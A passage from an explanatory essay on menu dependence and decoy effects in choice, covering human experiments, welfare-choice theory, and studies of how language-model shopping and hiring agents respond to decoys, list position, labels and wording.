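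The nearest evidence is a by-product of research on social status. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, Lee (2026) had six language models rank ten injured people and later choose between two patients, one with a hand injury and one with ringing in the ear. Qwen had ranked the hand injury sixth and the ringing eighth, but with only two patients it treated the ringing first in 199 of 200 runs. According to Lee's figures, Llama made the same switch in 149 of 200 runs, and Gemini switched towards the hand injury in 147.

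Lee suggests that models use broad rules for long lists but, with only two patients, reason more about hidden risks, such as a head injury behind the ringing. This is plausible, but the ten-person task also described the injuries in the most severe terms and set them in a disaster, while the two-patient task used mild phrases such as a stiff hand. Either difference could have caused the reversals. The middle of each model's ranking also varied a lot between runs.

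A model's pairwise verdicts can prove that it will break contraction consistency on some longer list. Suppose it treats Priya before Quentin, Quentin before Rosa, and Rosa before Priya. Whichever patient it puts first when all three are waiting would lose to one of the others in a pair. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) found such cycles when models compared emergency patients two at a time. They recommend counting the cycles before trusting any ranking built from the comparisons, and also checking whether repeated runs agree. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. On the emergency data, Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings agreed best between runs. These models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so current systems may well do better.

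Urgency ratings are easier to study, because a researcher can keep the patient's description fixed and change what surrounds it. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added single lines of context to the records of 352 children and told the models to ignore such details. A model they had fine-tuned on triage cases rated 37 children as less urgent when the added line said they arrived during a busy night or weekend, and 23 when it said they arrived on a weekday during the day. They say that strain on the hospital should not lower a child's urgency.

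The evidence that busyness caused this is mixed. The fine-tuned model lowered urgency for 21 children when the added line described a crowded department and for 35 when it described a quiet one. The base model lowered urgency less often for the busy night than for the weekday. Added text could change the fine-tuned model's ratings, since it raised every child's urgency when the line described an active seizure. None of these lines introduced another patient, so a rating that doesn't change with a sentence about crowding might still change when the agent also reads a sicker child's record.

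### Hiring several people at once

An employer filling one post can ask which candidate is best. Researchers usually have this case in mind when they test language models with decoy applicants. With two posts, that question has no fixed answer, because a candidate's value depends on who else is hired. In this invented example, a team's score on each skill is the score of its better member.

| Candidate | Programming | Statistics | Writing | Total alone |
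|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | 9 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Hakim | 8 | 7 | 3 | 18 |
| Ivy | 2 | 3 | 9 | 14 |

Hakim is stronger than Ivy overall, but Gina and Ivy make the best team, with 26 points, while Gina and Hakim get 20. If Kofi, who scores 2, 4 and 10, replaces Gina, the best team is Hakim and Kofi, with 25 points, so Hakim gets a job and Ivy doesn't. The agent has reversed its preference between Hakim and Ivy, even though it applied the same rule to every team.

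A new applicant can lead an employer to hire someone it would otherwise have rejected. Suppose two general practitioners and a surgeon apply for two posts at a clinic. The clinic hires the general practitioners, because the surgeon can't operate without an anaesthetist. If an anaesthetist had also applied, the clinic might have done better to hire the surgeon and the anaesthetist. Choosing this way violates contraction consistency for individual candidates but not for teams. For teams, the axiom requires that an agent that picks a team from a long list of candidates also picks it from any shorter list that includes all the team's members.

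Screening applications in batches is risky here. If the agent reads the surgeon's application with those of the general practitioners and keeps the best two, it eliminates the surgeon before it sees the anaesthetist. It should instead send forward strong candidates for each role and compare whole teams at the end. Fifty applicants for five posts make more than two million possible teams. The employer can't inspect them all, and an agent could defend almost any hire by appealing to the mix of skills. The employer should therefore write down which skills the team needs, and how much each is worth, before the agent reads any applications.

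## Users whose own choices depend on the menu

A decoy may sway the user as well as the agent. For example, a user might buy laptop B when the page lists only A and B, but buy A when it also lists the $1,200 laptop with the 16-hour battery. An agent buying for this user could choose what the user would have chosen, choose what it thinks the user really wants, or ask. How often this problem comes up depends on how strongly decoys affect people, which researchers have disputed since 2014.

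### How strongly decoys sway people

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, had 153 business students choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film, and television sets, each described by two numbers. One six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. A decoy meant to draw choices to the cheaper beer, the target, also cost $1.80 but had a rating of 40. Across the six products, adding a decoy raised the target's share in 18 of 24 comparisons, by 9.2 percentage points on average. Decoys like this one, which were worse than the target on its weaker attribute, added about 13 points. Decoys comparable to a beer priced between the original two added 4.

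Those figures compare different groups of students. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys, so each student's choices can be compared. Out of 552 pairs of choices, 69 went to the target with the decoy present and to the competitor without it. But 40 went the opposite way, which a decoy effect can't explain. If chance produced about 40 switches in each direction, the decoy accounts for the remaining 29, or 5% of the pairs. Some students may have repeated their earlier answers from memory, so the true figure could be higher. Still, an agent that sees its user switch once has little evidence that the decoy was the reason.

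Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies in which people could taste, see or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number. None showed an attraction effect. When people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, adding a half-strength grape drink (the decoy) lowered the share choosing normal grape (the target) from 53% to 39%, although that drop could be chance. The researchers then presented the same options in two ways, showing a gamble's odds as a percentage or a shaded wheel, and a television's picture quality as a rating or a photograph. The table gives the target's share without and with the decoy.

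| Options | People | Shown as numbers | Shown as pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, larger prizes | 507 | 14%, then 28% | 24%, then 26% |
| Gambles, smaller prizes | 791 | 21%, then 37% | 34%, then 35% |
| Televisions | 240 | 33%, then 57% | 53%, then 35% |

Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reported that 11 of 91 attempts to produce the effect succeeded reliably. Pictures and verbal descriptions again made it smaller. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020), in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, reported no effect.

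The three original researchers replied in 2014 that a decoy works only if people notice that the target beats it and don't already have a firm preference between the target and the competitor. This is a fair defence of their 1982 experiment, and they had already warned then that extra options or attributes would make dominance harder to see. But they also concede much of the criticism, because shoppers often have firm preferences and real products have many attributes.

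Rath and Marupudi, in *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect*, describe a consensus that the effect is robust when the options are presented as numbers, but it can fail even then. Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou (2021), in *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect*, gave each participant a single choice between lotteries and paid out the result. Without a decoy, 66% of 74 people chose the target, compared with 54% of 78 people with one. The difference was not significant, and the result does not support an attraction effect, which would have raised the target's share.

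The largest test outside the laboratory is *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), which covers 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. The researchers took prices from the till and measured quality by users' ratings on the wine app Vivino. They picked 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other higher rated, and compared how each pair sold alongside different wines. When one wine of a pair was both cheaper and higher rated than the average of the other wines on sale, its share of the pair's sales rose by one or two percentage points. The effect was much weaker among people who bought wine often.

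Nobody assigned wines to shops at random, and the listed controls do not include the shop, so differences between the shops' customers might explain a shift this small. The researchers also had to infer what was on the shelf from what people bought that day, which leaves out any wine so bad that nobody bought it. Devine and colleagues cite a field experiment on a flight-comparison site that found no attraction effect among recommended flights.

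A laptop shopper comparing prices and battery hours is therefore more exposed to decoys than someone choosing a flat from photographs. An assistant could increase the flat hunter's exposure by turning the photographs into scores. When Frederick and colleagues had people rate the televisions' pictures before choosing, the decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%. The equivalent test with gambles found no such effect, so the risk is worth testing for but not established.

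### Copy, correct or ask

Suppose that decoys do sway our shopper, and that we have seen the shopper's choices from three menus. D is the $1,200 decoy. The last three columns show what an agent would do on each menu under three policies.

| Menu | User alone | Copy the user | Correct the user | Act where choices agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | B | B | B | Ask: A or B? |
| {A, B, D} | A | A | B | Ask: A or B? |
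| {B, D} | B | B | B | B |

Copying gives the user what they would have bought anyway, and it respects any good reason they had for switching, such as something they learned from the longer menu. But the agent inherits the user's violation of contraction consistency, so a seller can get it to buy A by adding D to the page. The policy is also vague. An agent may search 500 laptops when its user would have looked at three, and if the user's choices depend on the menu, we can't say what they would have bought without specifying which three.

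To correct the user's choices, the agent has to work out the ranking behind them and follow it. The table is based on the assumption that the choice from {A, B} shows what the user wants and that adding D distorts it, which gives the ranking B, A, D. But {A, B} is also a menu, and it could be the one that distorts the choice. The user may look only at price when there are two laptops and weigh price and battery life properly when there are three. Then the true ranking is A, B, D, and buying B from {A, B} was the mistake. Both explanations fit all three rows, but they rank A and B in opposite orders, so the agent's choice from any menu containing both depends on which explanation it accepts.

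Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant made this dependence explicit in a 2012 paper on eliciting welfare preferences. They treat a person's varying choices as the output of some process that distorts an underlying preference, and ask which preferences could have produced those choices given that process. The method is only as good as the description of the process. An agent would need evidence to tell which of the two stories fits our shopper. For example, it could point out that D is worse than A in both respects and see whether the shopper still wants A.

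The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to avoid guessing in 2009. They say that a person *unambiguously* chooses x over y if the person never picks y when x is also available:

x P* y if c(M) ≠ y for every menu M that contains both x and y.

Our shopper never takes D when A or B is available, so A P* D and B P* D. P* doesn't rank A against B, because the shopper has taken each of them when the other was available. An agent can act on P* when P* leaves only one option, and ask the user when it leaves several, as in the last column of the table.

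P* cannot contain a cycle if the data cover every menu. Suppose A beat B, B beat D and D beat A. The shopper has to choose something from {A, B, D}, but whichever option they chose, another option on the menu would rule it out. So every menu has at least one option that nothing else on it beats, and the agent always has something to buy or ask about.

The relation becomes less useful as evidence accumulates. A choice from a new menu can break the agreement among earlier choices but can never restore it, so one mistake by a tired shopper would make the agent ask about A and B every time from then on. With people as inconsistent as the students in the 1982 study, an agent would have to relax the rule, perhaps by counting 19 matching choices out of 20 as agreement. Consistent choices can also be mistaken. If every shop prints the price in large type and the battery life in small type, a user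 may consistently pick cheap laptops that they regret. Bernheim and Rangel allow for this by discarding choices when there is separate evidence that the person misunderstood the options.

### Does the user have a ranking to find?

In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised the assumption behind correcting people's choices. They argued that behavioural economists tend to picture a person as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, and welfare policy as a way of giving the inner agent what it wants. They saw no psychological evidence for this agent. Suppose a cafeteria customer picks cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, the customer might still want a different dessert when the display changes, because what people feel like eating may depend on what they see first.

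If that is right about our shopper, there is no stable preference for correction to recover. The agent would be replacing the user's unstable preference with one of its own and describing the result as the user's. The objection doesn't apply to copying the user's choices or to acting on agreement among them, since P* is defined by choices alone.

The objection is strong for desserts but weaker for laptops, because the shopper has said what the laptop is for. If they regularly spend 14 hours away from a socket, A's battery will last and B's won't, whichever laptop they would have chosen themselves. The objection applies fully when both laptops meet the shopper's needs and the choice is only a matter of taste.

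Asking the user is the natural response in that case, but the options shown with the question can change the answer. This user will choose B if the agent shows only A and B, but A if D is also on the screen. Filling the basket and requesting approval can also influence the choice. When Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou gave people the competitor's lottery ticket at the start and let them swap it, 61% ended up with it, compared with 45% of those who chose from the same three lotteries without being given a ticket first. An agent can avoid presenting a menu of laptops by asking about use, such as how long the user needs to work without plugging in.

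Questions also take time, and decoys mostly matter when the options are close in value. If the difference in value is below a threshold, which the user could set, the agent should pick by a fixed rule, such as taking the cheaper laptop. The rule is arbitrary, but a seller can't change the outcome by listing D.

Copying the user's dependence on the menu looks like the weakest of the three policies for a shopping agent. It is hard to define for long lists, it passes on the influence of whoever designed the page, and there is little evidence that menus sway any given user in a stable way. Correction is defensible where the user's stated purpose decides between the options. Otherwise, the agent should act where the user's choices agree across menus and ask about the rest when enough is at stake.

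### Do models that imitate people copy their context effects?

An agent that copies its user has to predict what the user would choose. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how well language models do this. Each *digital twin* was a language model prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities, economic preferences and other topics, about 128,000 characters in all. The researchers ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on people and their twins, and compared each person with their own twin.

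Across people, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real answers. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person reached 0.15, and one given no personal information reached 0.08.

One of the studies tested context effects. The twins showed no statistically significant attraction effect, but the p-value of 0.10 is compatible with a modest one. Neither the twins nor the people showed a compromise effect, so we can't use that result to judge whether twins copy human context effects.

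Results for other biases suggest that the twins tend to err by being less biased than people. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the data behind these twins, compared people with their twins in classic experiments. In five experiments that tested the same people under different conditions, the twins matched the human result in two. About 45% of people refused a vaccine in one scenario, but only 4% of their twins did. In another test, the twins always took the option that standard theory recommends, which people took about 30% of the time. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins answered correctly, so the misleading number that normally pulls people's guesses towards it had no effect.

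Peng and colleagues call this distortion "hyper-rationality" and suggest that twins may be more promising as well-informed advisers than as copies. A developer who tries to build an agent that copies its user may therefore unintentionally build one that corrects the user. The corrections would also lean towards the underlying model's values, because the twins had ideological biases that the researchers trace to that model. The participants answered in spring 2025, and newer models may imitate individuals better.

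### When an accurate shortlist misleads

Under assistance the user makes the final choice, so any distortion in how they compare options comes back in. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model what follows from this in a market with three products of high, middle and low quality. A shopper who values each unit of quality at θ gets a true benefit of

θ × quality − price

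from a purchase. When the shopper compares two products, however, the attribute on which they differ more in percentage terms stands out. It keeps its full weight, and the other attribute gets only a fraction δ of its weight, where δ is between a half and 1. If price stands out, the benefit seems to be

δ × θ × quality − price.

Without AI, the shopper sees only the two products the platform hosts. Under assistance, an AI system ranks all three products by true benefit and shows the best two, which the shopper then compares in the same distorted way. Under delegation, the system picks the best product and the shopper only approves it. Sellers know which arrangement applies and set their prices accordingly.

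An accurate shortlist can leave a shopper worse off, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose each point of quality is worth $100 to the shopper, δ is 0.6, and the platform hosts the premium and basic laptops. The assistant adds a middle laptop from another site, and the competition lowers the premium laptop's price from $500 to $480 and the basic laptop's from $180 to $160.

| Comparison | Laptop | Quality | Price | True benefit | Seeming benefit |
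|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Premium | 10 | $500 | $500 | $100 |
| Without AI | Basic | 4 | $180 | $220 | $60 |
| Assistant's shortlist | Premium | 10 | $480 | $520 | $120 |
| Assistant's shortlist | Middle | 8 | $330 | $470 | $150 |

Price stands out in both comparisons. Without AI, the shopper buys the premium laptop and gains $500. With AI, the assistant correctly puts the premium laptop first, and its price is now lower. But the shopper compares it with the middle laptop and thinks an extra $150 is too much for two points of quality. The shopper buys the middle laptop and gains $470, $30 less than without the assistant. Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox. They prove that it can occur at the prices sellers would set, even while consumers as a whole gain from the assistant.

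Showing a worse laptop in second place would have helped. At the new prices, the basic laptop has a seeming benefit of $80, so a shopper who saw it beside the premium one would have bought the premium one and gained $520. An assistant that chose the menu this way would be correcting the user's choice much as a seller steers it with a decoy, and the user might reasonably want to know about it. Guo and colleagues leave such a choice-aware assistant to later work.

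Under delegation, the shopper no longer makes the comparison. At any given prices, the agent buys the premium laptop and the shopper does at least as well as before. But delegation also changes prices. Shoppers who undervalue quality see little difference between a good laptop and a slightly better one, so sellers have to compete on price. An agent that gives quality its full weight reduces that competition. Suppose the platform hosts products of quality 1 and 0.9, the outside product has quality 0.5, and δ is 0.6. By the paper's formulas, the best product's price is then 63% higher under delegation than without AI, and the second-best product's is 49% higher. Whenever both prices rise like this, consumers as a group lose. A single user who switches to an agent would not move prices, so the loss arises only when delegation is widespread.

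The model is theoretical and uses no data on real shoppers, and many of its assumptions favour the AI system. The system has exact information on how much each shopper values quality, and the platform's revenue doesn't affect its ranking. Production costs nothing, every shopper has the same δ, and approving the agent's pick involves no distortion. An assistant that had worse information or earned commissions could do more harm than the one in the model.

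The paper also assumes that the distorted weights are a mistake. It cites Bernheim and Rangel for judging welfare by true benefit, but their method would require separate evidence of a mistake before setting any choices aside. If our shopper, on reflection, values a point of quality at $60, then the "seeming" column is correct, and the move from the premium laptop at $500 to the middle one at $330 is a gain of $50 instead of a loss of $30.

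## Experiments on language models that choose from a list

Handing a choice to an agent protects the user from decoys only if decoys don't sway the agent. Researchers have tested this on language models since 2023 by asking a model to choose between two options and then adding a third. Many other experiments keep the options the same and change their order, their labels or the wording of the request. Those experiments can't show menu dependence, but they show that such changes can affect a model's choices and so distort a test for menu dependence.

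### Decoys before and after instruction tuning

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually train it on instructions paired with good answers (*instruction tuning*), and often on people's ratings of its answers. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested whether this further training makes models more prone to human biases, including the attraction effect. They adapted Huber and colleagues' 1982 consumer experiment. Models chose between two frying pans, phones, cars or properties. For example, one phone cost $130 and had a quality rating of 40, while the other cost $350 and had a rating of 60. The researchers then added a decoy that was worse than one of the two options (the target) on price, rating or both. They repeated each question with the options in every order.

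The table gives the change in the target's share when the decoy joined the menu, in percentage points.

| Model | Instruction-tuned | Dearer option as target | Cheaper option as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (GPT-3) | No | −15 | −17 |
| DaVinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | Yes | −2 | +8 |
| T5 | No | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5 | Yes | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral | No | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Yes | +24 | −3 |
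| GPT-4 | Yes | +38 | +5 |

A positive number indicates a violation of regularity, unless it is small enough to be due to chance. The clearest violation is GPT-4's gain of 38 points for the more expensive target. Its gain of 5 points for the cheaper target was not significant.

Some of the negative numbers reflect a position effect rather than menu dependence caused by decoys. DaVinci almost always chose the last option. Over a full set of orders, the target comes last half the time with two options and a third of the time with three, so a model that always takes the last option scores −17.

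Flan-T5 chose the more expensive option nearly every time, even without a decoy. When the decoy was even more expensive, the model sometimes chose the decoy. A buyer who consistently ranked products from most to least expensive would do the same, but that ranking doesn't explain why the cheaper option gained 20 points when it was the target.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning introduces or amplifies biases, but the evidence on decoys is mixed. Tuning made Mistral much more sensitive to decoys when the target was the more expensive option, but made no significant difference when it was the cheaper one. It moved T5's two scores in opposite directions. DaVinci-003 may score higher than DaVinci only because DaVinci always chose the last option and DaVinci-003 did not. GPT-4 has no public untuned version to compare it with.

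### Two job candidates or three

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as a fair recruiter. The models filled posts in six occupations: nurse, house cleaner, social psychologist, welder, mechanical engineer and software developer. Each post required two qualifications, and the prompt said that they were equally important. In the control condition there were two candidates, and in the treatment condition a decoy joined them. One set of candidates for the nursing post looked like this:

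| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The models had to reply with a single letter. Because the models favour certain letters and list positions, the researchers presented the options in every order and combined the results. They collected 100 answers per order from GPT-4, or 600 in each condition. For GPT-3.5, they read the probability of each letter directly from the model.

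The decoy raised the target's share in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in all but mechanical engineer with GPT-4. Only the menu had changed and the researchers had averaged over option orders, so this is menu dependence in the strict sense, and it violates regularity. When they gave the decoy the same engineering degree as the target, it raised the target's share for the mechanical engineer too.

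Valkanova and Yordanov then gave the third candidate every possible combination of qualifications. Some of these candidates were phantom decoys, which were better than the target but could not be hired because they had no work permit. The table's last column shows what should happen if the model is unsure how good the candidates are and learns from comparing them, as in the account by Howes and colleagues.

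| Third candidate | Observed effect on the target's share | If the model learns from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the target only | Rises | Rises |
| Worse than the competitor only | Falls | Falls |
| Worse than both | Changes little | Changes little |
| Better than the target, but a phantom | Often rises | Falls |
| Extreme, so that the target is in the middle | Rises, mainly with GPT-4 | Rises only if qualifications multiply |

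The researchers also varied the candidates' gender by writing "his" or "her" in the descriptions. With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target only when both had the same gender. In two occupations, a male decoy made the model less likely to choose a female target. With GPT-4, the decoy's gender made no significant difference overall. It had no effect in three occupations, but in the other three the decoy worked better when its gender matched both the target's gender and the stereotype for the job.

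Valkanova and Yordanov added a warning that explained the attraction effect, gave an example of a biased hiring decision and recommended ways to avoid one. On average, the warning didn't significantly reduce the bias in either model. With GPT-4, it reduced or even reversed the effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist but slightly increased it for other jobs. An average over six occupations could miss a modest benefit, but an employer couldn't rely on a warning that weakens the bias for some jobs and strengthens it for others. Four different descriptions of the recruiter's role made no significant difference either.

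Decoys can turn up in real applicant pools without anyone planning them. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an old CV left in a database may act as a decoy for the same person's current one. (They also note that applicants could send in a fake, weaker application on purpose.)

### Do the two defences cover these choices?

For the nursing post, the information in the third file, the decoy, is a weak defence of a switch to the target. If the agent treats the files as a sample of the labour market, the decoy makes clinical decision-making look like the scarcer skill, since the three candidates average 3.7 years of it and 4.7 years of patient care. That is a reason to favour the competitor, who has six years of clinical experience, but the decoy increased the target's share of choices instead.

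The defence from uncertain estimates does better at first, correctly predicting the first three rows of the table of third candidates. However, a crude bonus for any candidate who beats another would produce the same three rows, and the results with phantom candidates are evidence against learning. A stronger candidate who lacks a work permit should still lower the agent's estimate of the target, but the target often gained, as it often does when people see phantom products. A pronoun shouldn't affect how much a recruiter learns from comparing years of experience, either.

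The choice also involved very little uncertainty. With equal weights, the target and the competitor each total nine years and the decoy totals seven. An agent that adds these up knows that the first two are tied and learns nothing from the decoy. GPT-4 had to answer with one letter without writing out any working, so noisy arithmetic may well explain part of its behaviour.

The compromise effect is harder to judge. The prompt asked for extensive expertise in both skills, which could justify preferring balanced candidates. But that preference should already show when only two candidates apply, and a candidate with three years in one skill and six in the other is as balanced as one with the reverse.

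### Tests on newer models

Kevin Bösch reported in 2025 that decoys also affect what agents buy when they operate a shopping site by reading the page, planning and clicking. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) cites this result, by a member of the same team, without giving the size of the effect. The result suggests that decoy effects aren't confined to models that answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, but a shopper couldn't use it to estimate how often an agent would buy the wrong laptop.

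In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) report the most direct menu test of models in use in 2026. They had twelve models choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. They then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others. Unlike a usual decoy, this portfolio is worse than both original options, so it shouldn't favour one over the other. The models again answered with a single letter and no reasoning, and the researchers corrected for the order of the options.

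They measured how much the odds between the two original portfolios moved. If D is the change in the logarithm of those odds,

index = 2 / (1 + e^|D|).

An index of 1 means that the odds stayed the same, as Luce's rule requires. An index of 0.5 means that they changed by a factor of three. The table converts some of the scores into percentages, assuming for simplicity that a model's average applies to every menu and that the model never picks the third portfolio.

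| Model | Index | Change in odds | A 50% share could rise to | A 99% share could fall to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.920 | 1.2 times | 54% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 1.5 times | 60% | 98.5% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 3 times | 75% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 5.6 times | 85% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.122 | 15 times | 94% | 87% |

A faithful agent need not keep odds constant, as the clone example showed, but in this experiment the difference between constant odds and regularity hardly matters. If the model never chooses the inferior portfolio, the original two still share 100% of the choices. Any change in their odds then raises the share of one of them, which also violates regularity.

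The closer the original choice was, the more the user would notice. The same change in odds that turns a tie into a 75% preference would lower a 99% preference only to about 97%. Consistent with this, Buchanan and Foster report that the models' rankings were fairly stable but the strength of their preferences was not, and that the instability becomes visible only when a model is nearly indifferent between options.

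The scores are a poor guide to which model is most consistent. A model that picked at random on every menu would score a perfect 1. Llama's score is high partly for this reason, since a given difference in value changed its log-odds only about 1/38 as much as it changed Gemma's. For most of the commercial models, the researchers had to estimate the odds from repeated answers. Because the index counts changes in either direction, chance differences between two sets of answers lower the score even if the model's true odds are constant. The researchers avoided this problem with Gemma by reading its probabilities directly, so its low score is better evidence of menu dependence than Claude's.

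Neither defence applies to this result, since the prompt gave exact figures for each portfolio and the third was plainly worse than the other two. The result also conflicts with Valkanova and Yordanov's finding that a candidate worse than both finalists made little difference. The studies used different models, tasks and measures, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

### Where an option appears on the page

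A menu experiment has to separate the effect of adding an option from the effect of where options appear. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) show how large position effects can be. They built ACES, a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, they created 500 random arrangements, shuffling the products and varying their prices, ratings and labels. We can calculate from their estimated coefficients how often each agent would pick each position if all eight listings were identical. An agent with no position effect would pick each position 12.5% of the time.

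| Model | Most favoured position | Share | Least favoured position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

Moving a product from the bottom right corner to either of the middle columns of the top row raised its share of Claude's choices from 4.5% to 23% or 27%. Position also mattered when the agents received a plain text list with no images, so how the models view a page can't be the only cause. Telling them to ignore position didn't substantially reduce the effect. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a correction made for one version could make the next version's bias worse.

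ACES always displays eight products, so it doesn't show what happens when one is added or removed. The formula that Allouah and colleagues fitted is also a version of Luce's rule, and therefore assumes that the odds of choosing one product over another don't depend on the rest of the page. Because prices varied at random, their data could still be used to test whether an agent ever chose a product less often when a rival became more expensive, which a random utility model doesn't allow.

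*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people. Its system, ABxLab, alters web pages before the agent sees them. In the main experiments, 17 models each chose between two products shown in separate browser tabs. The agents wrote out their reasoning before every action. The table gives the effect of viewing a product first, in percentage points, for some of the models. A negative number means the agent favoured the second product.

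| Chooser | Products as sold | Ratings matched | Ratings and prices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +89 | +92 | +93 |
| GPT-5 | +17 | −2 | −5 |
| GPT-4o | −10 | −27 | −40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | −11 | −47 |
| People | +4 | – | – |

Order had a significant effect on 4 of the 17 models when the products kept their original ratings and prices, on 13 when the ratings were equal, and on 13 when both ratings and prices were equal. Several of the effects were much larger in the last case. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. The 30 people showed an effect of only 4 points, which was not significant, but they saw the products only with their original ratings and prices. People might also rely more on order when the options are otherwise similar, so we can't tell how they would compare with Gemini's 47-point effect.

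Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical portfolios. On average, GPT-4o chose the option with one particular letter more than 99% of the time, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 had even stronger letter preferences. But when one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models favoured it once the researchers had corrected for order. Position therefore decides far more choices when the options are close in value. This doesn't hurt an investor choosing between identical portfolios, but a shop selling the same laptop at the same price as a competitor could lose nearly every sale because of its place on the page.

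A strong position effect might produce an attraction effect. Suppose an agent chooses the second listing unless another listing beats it in every respect, in which case it chooses the better one. With only A and B, each gets half the purchases, averaged over orders. When the decoy D is added, each of the three listings is second in a third of the orders. The agent chooses A whenever D is second, so A's share rises to two-thirds. Averaging over orders doesn't remove this effect, which is a real violation of regularity. This explanation is a conjecture, but it is easy to check because A should gain only in the orders that put D second. It would also fit Buchanan and Foster's observation that the models with the strongest position effects tended to have the least stable odds.

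### Labels, wording and extra reasoning

Two experiments from September 2026, both with the menu fixed at two options, tested whether more reasoning makes agents' choices steadier. Halimeh and colleagues had 3,600 agents, built on six models, choose between two products in each of six categories in a simulated grocery shop. Some agents found one product already selected, while others saw one labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. Half the agents ran with reasoning switched off and half with a high level of reasoning.

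| Condition | Picked the promoted product, no reasoning | Picked it, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No promotion | 50% | 49% |
| Already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Reasoning made the models less likely to choose the preselected product, especially the larger models. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose it 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with reasoning, which is about chance. Reasoning slightly strengthened the effect of the satisfaction label. Halimeh and colleagues describe both promotions as nudges, but a box ticked by the shop is much weaker evidence of quality than other customers' satisfaction. The user had stated no preference between the products, and other customers' satisfaction is a sensible reason to choose one. An agent that follows the label nearly every time may be gullible about its source, but it isn't inconsistent.

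*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) reports 140,000 trials in which twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose between a standard and a premium version of the same kind of product. In the paper, "context" means the wording around the choice. For example, one version of a request might describe the purchase as a treat and the other as ordinary and practical. The average model chose the premium product more than twice as often when the wording suggested pleasure as when it suggested a practical need.

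Larger models were not reliably less sensitive. In the Qwen 3 family, the two largest models reacted less than the two smallest, but the largest Gemma 3 model reacted about three times as strongly as the smallest. Step-by-step reasoning didn't reduce the effect in the four Qwen models tested with and without it, and it increased the effect in two of them.

Users would want much of this sensitivity. If a shopper says that they are replacing something and don't want to overpay, an agent should lean towards the cheaper product, and a more capable model might do so more readily. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may be inferring the user's preferences. Sensitivity to other wording is harder to justify. Describing payment as coming from a gift card instead of a bank account raised the rate of premium choices by 36%, even though the user would keep any unspent money in both cases.

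The wording, like position, had the most influence when a model was close to indifferent without it. Earlier requests in the same prompt also affected the models' choices. When eight other shopping questions came before a neutral one, the models chose the premium option an average of 49% of the time if all eight suggested practical needs and 74% if all eight suggested pleasure. The earlier questions came without answers, so the models weren't copying previous choices. A tester who shows an agent the short menu and then the long one in a single conversation could therefore mistake the influence of the first question for an effect of the added option.

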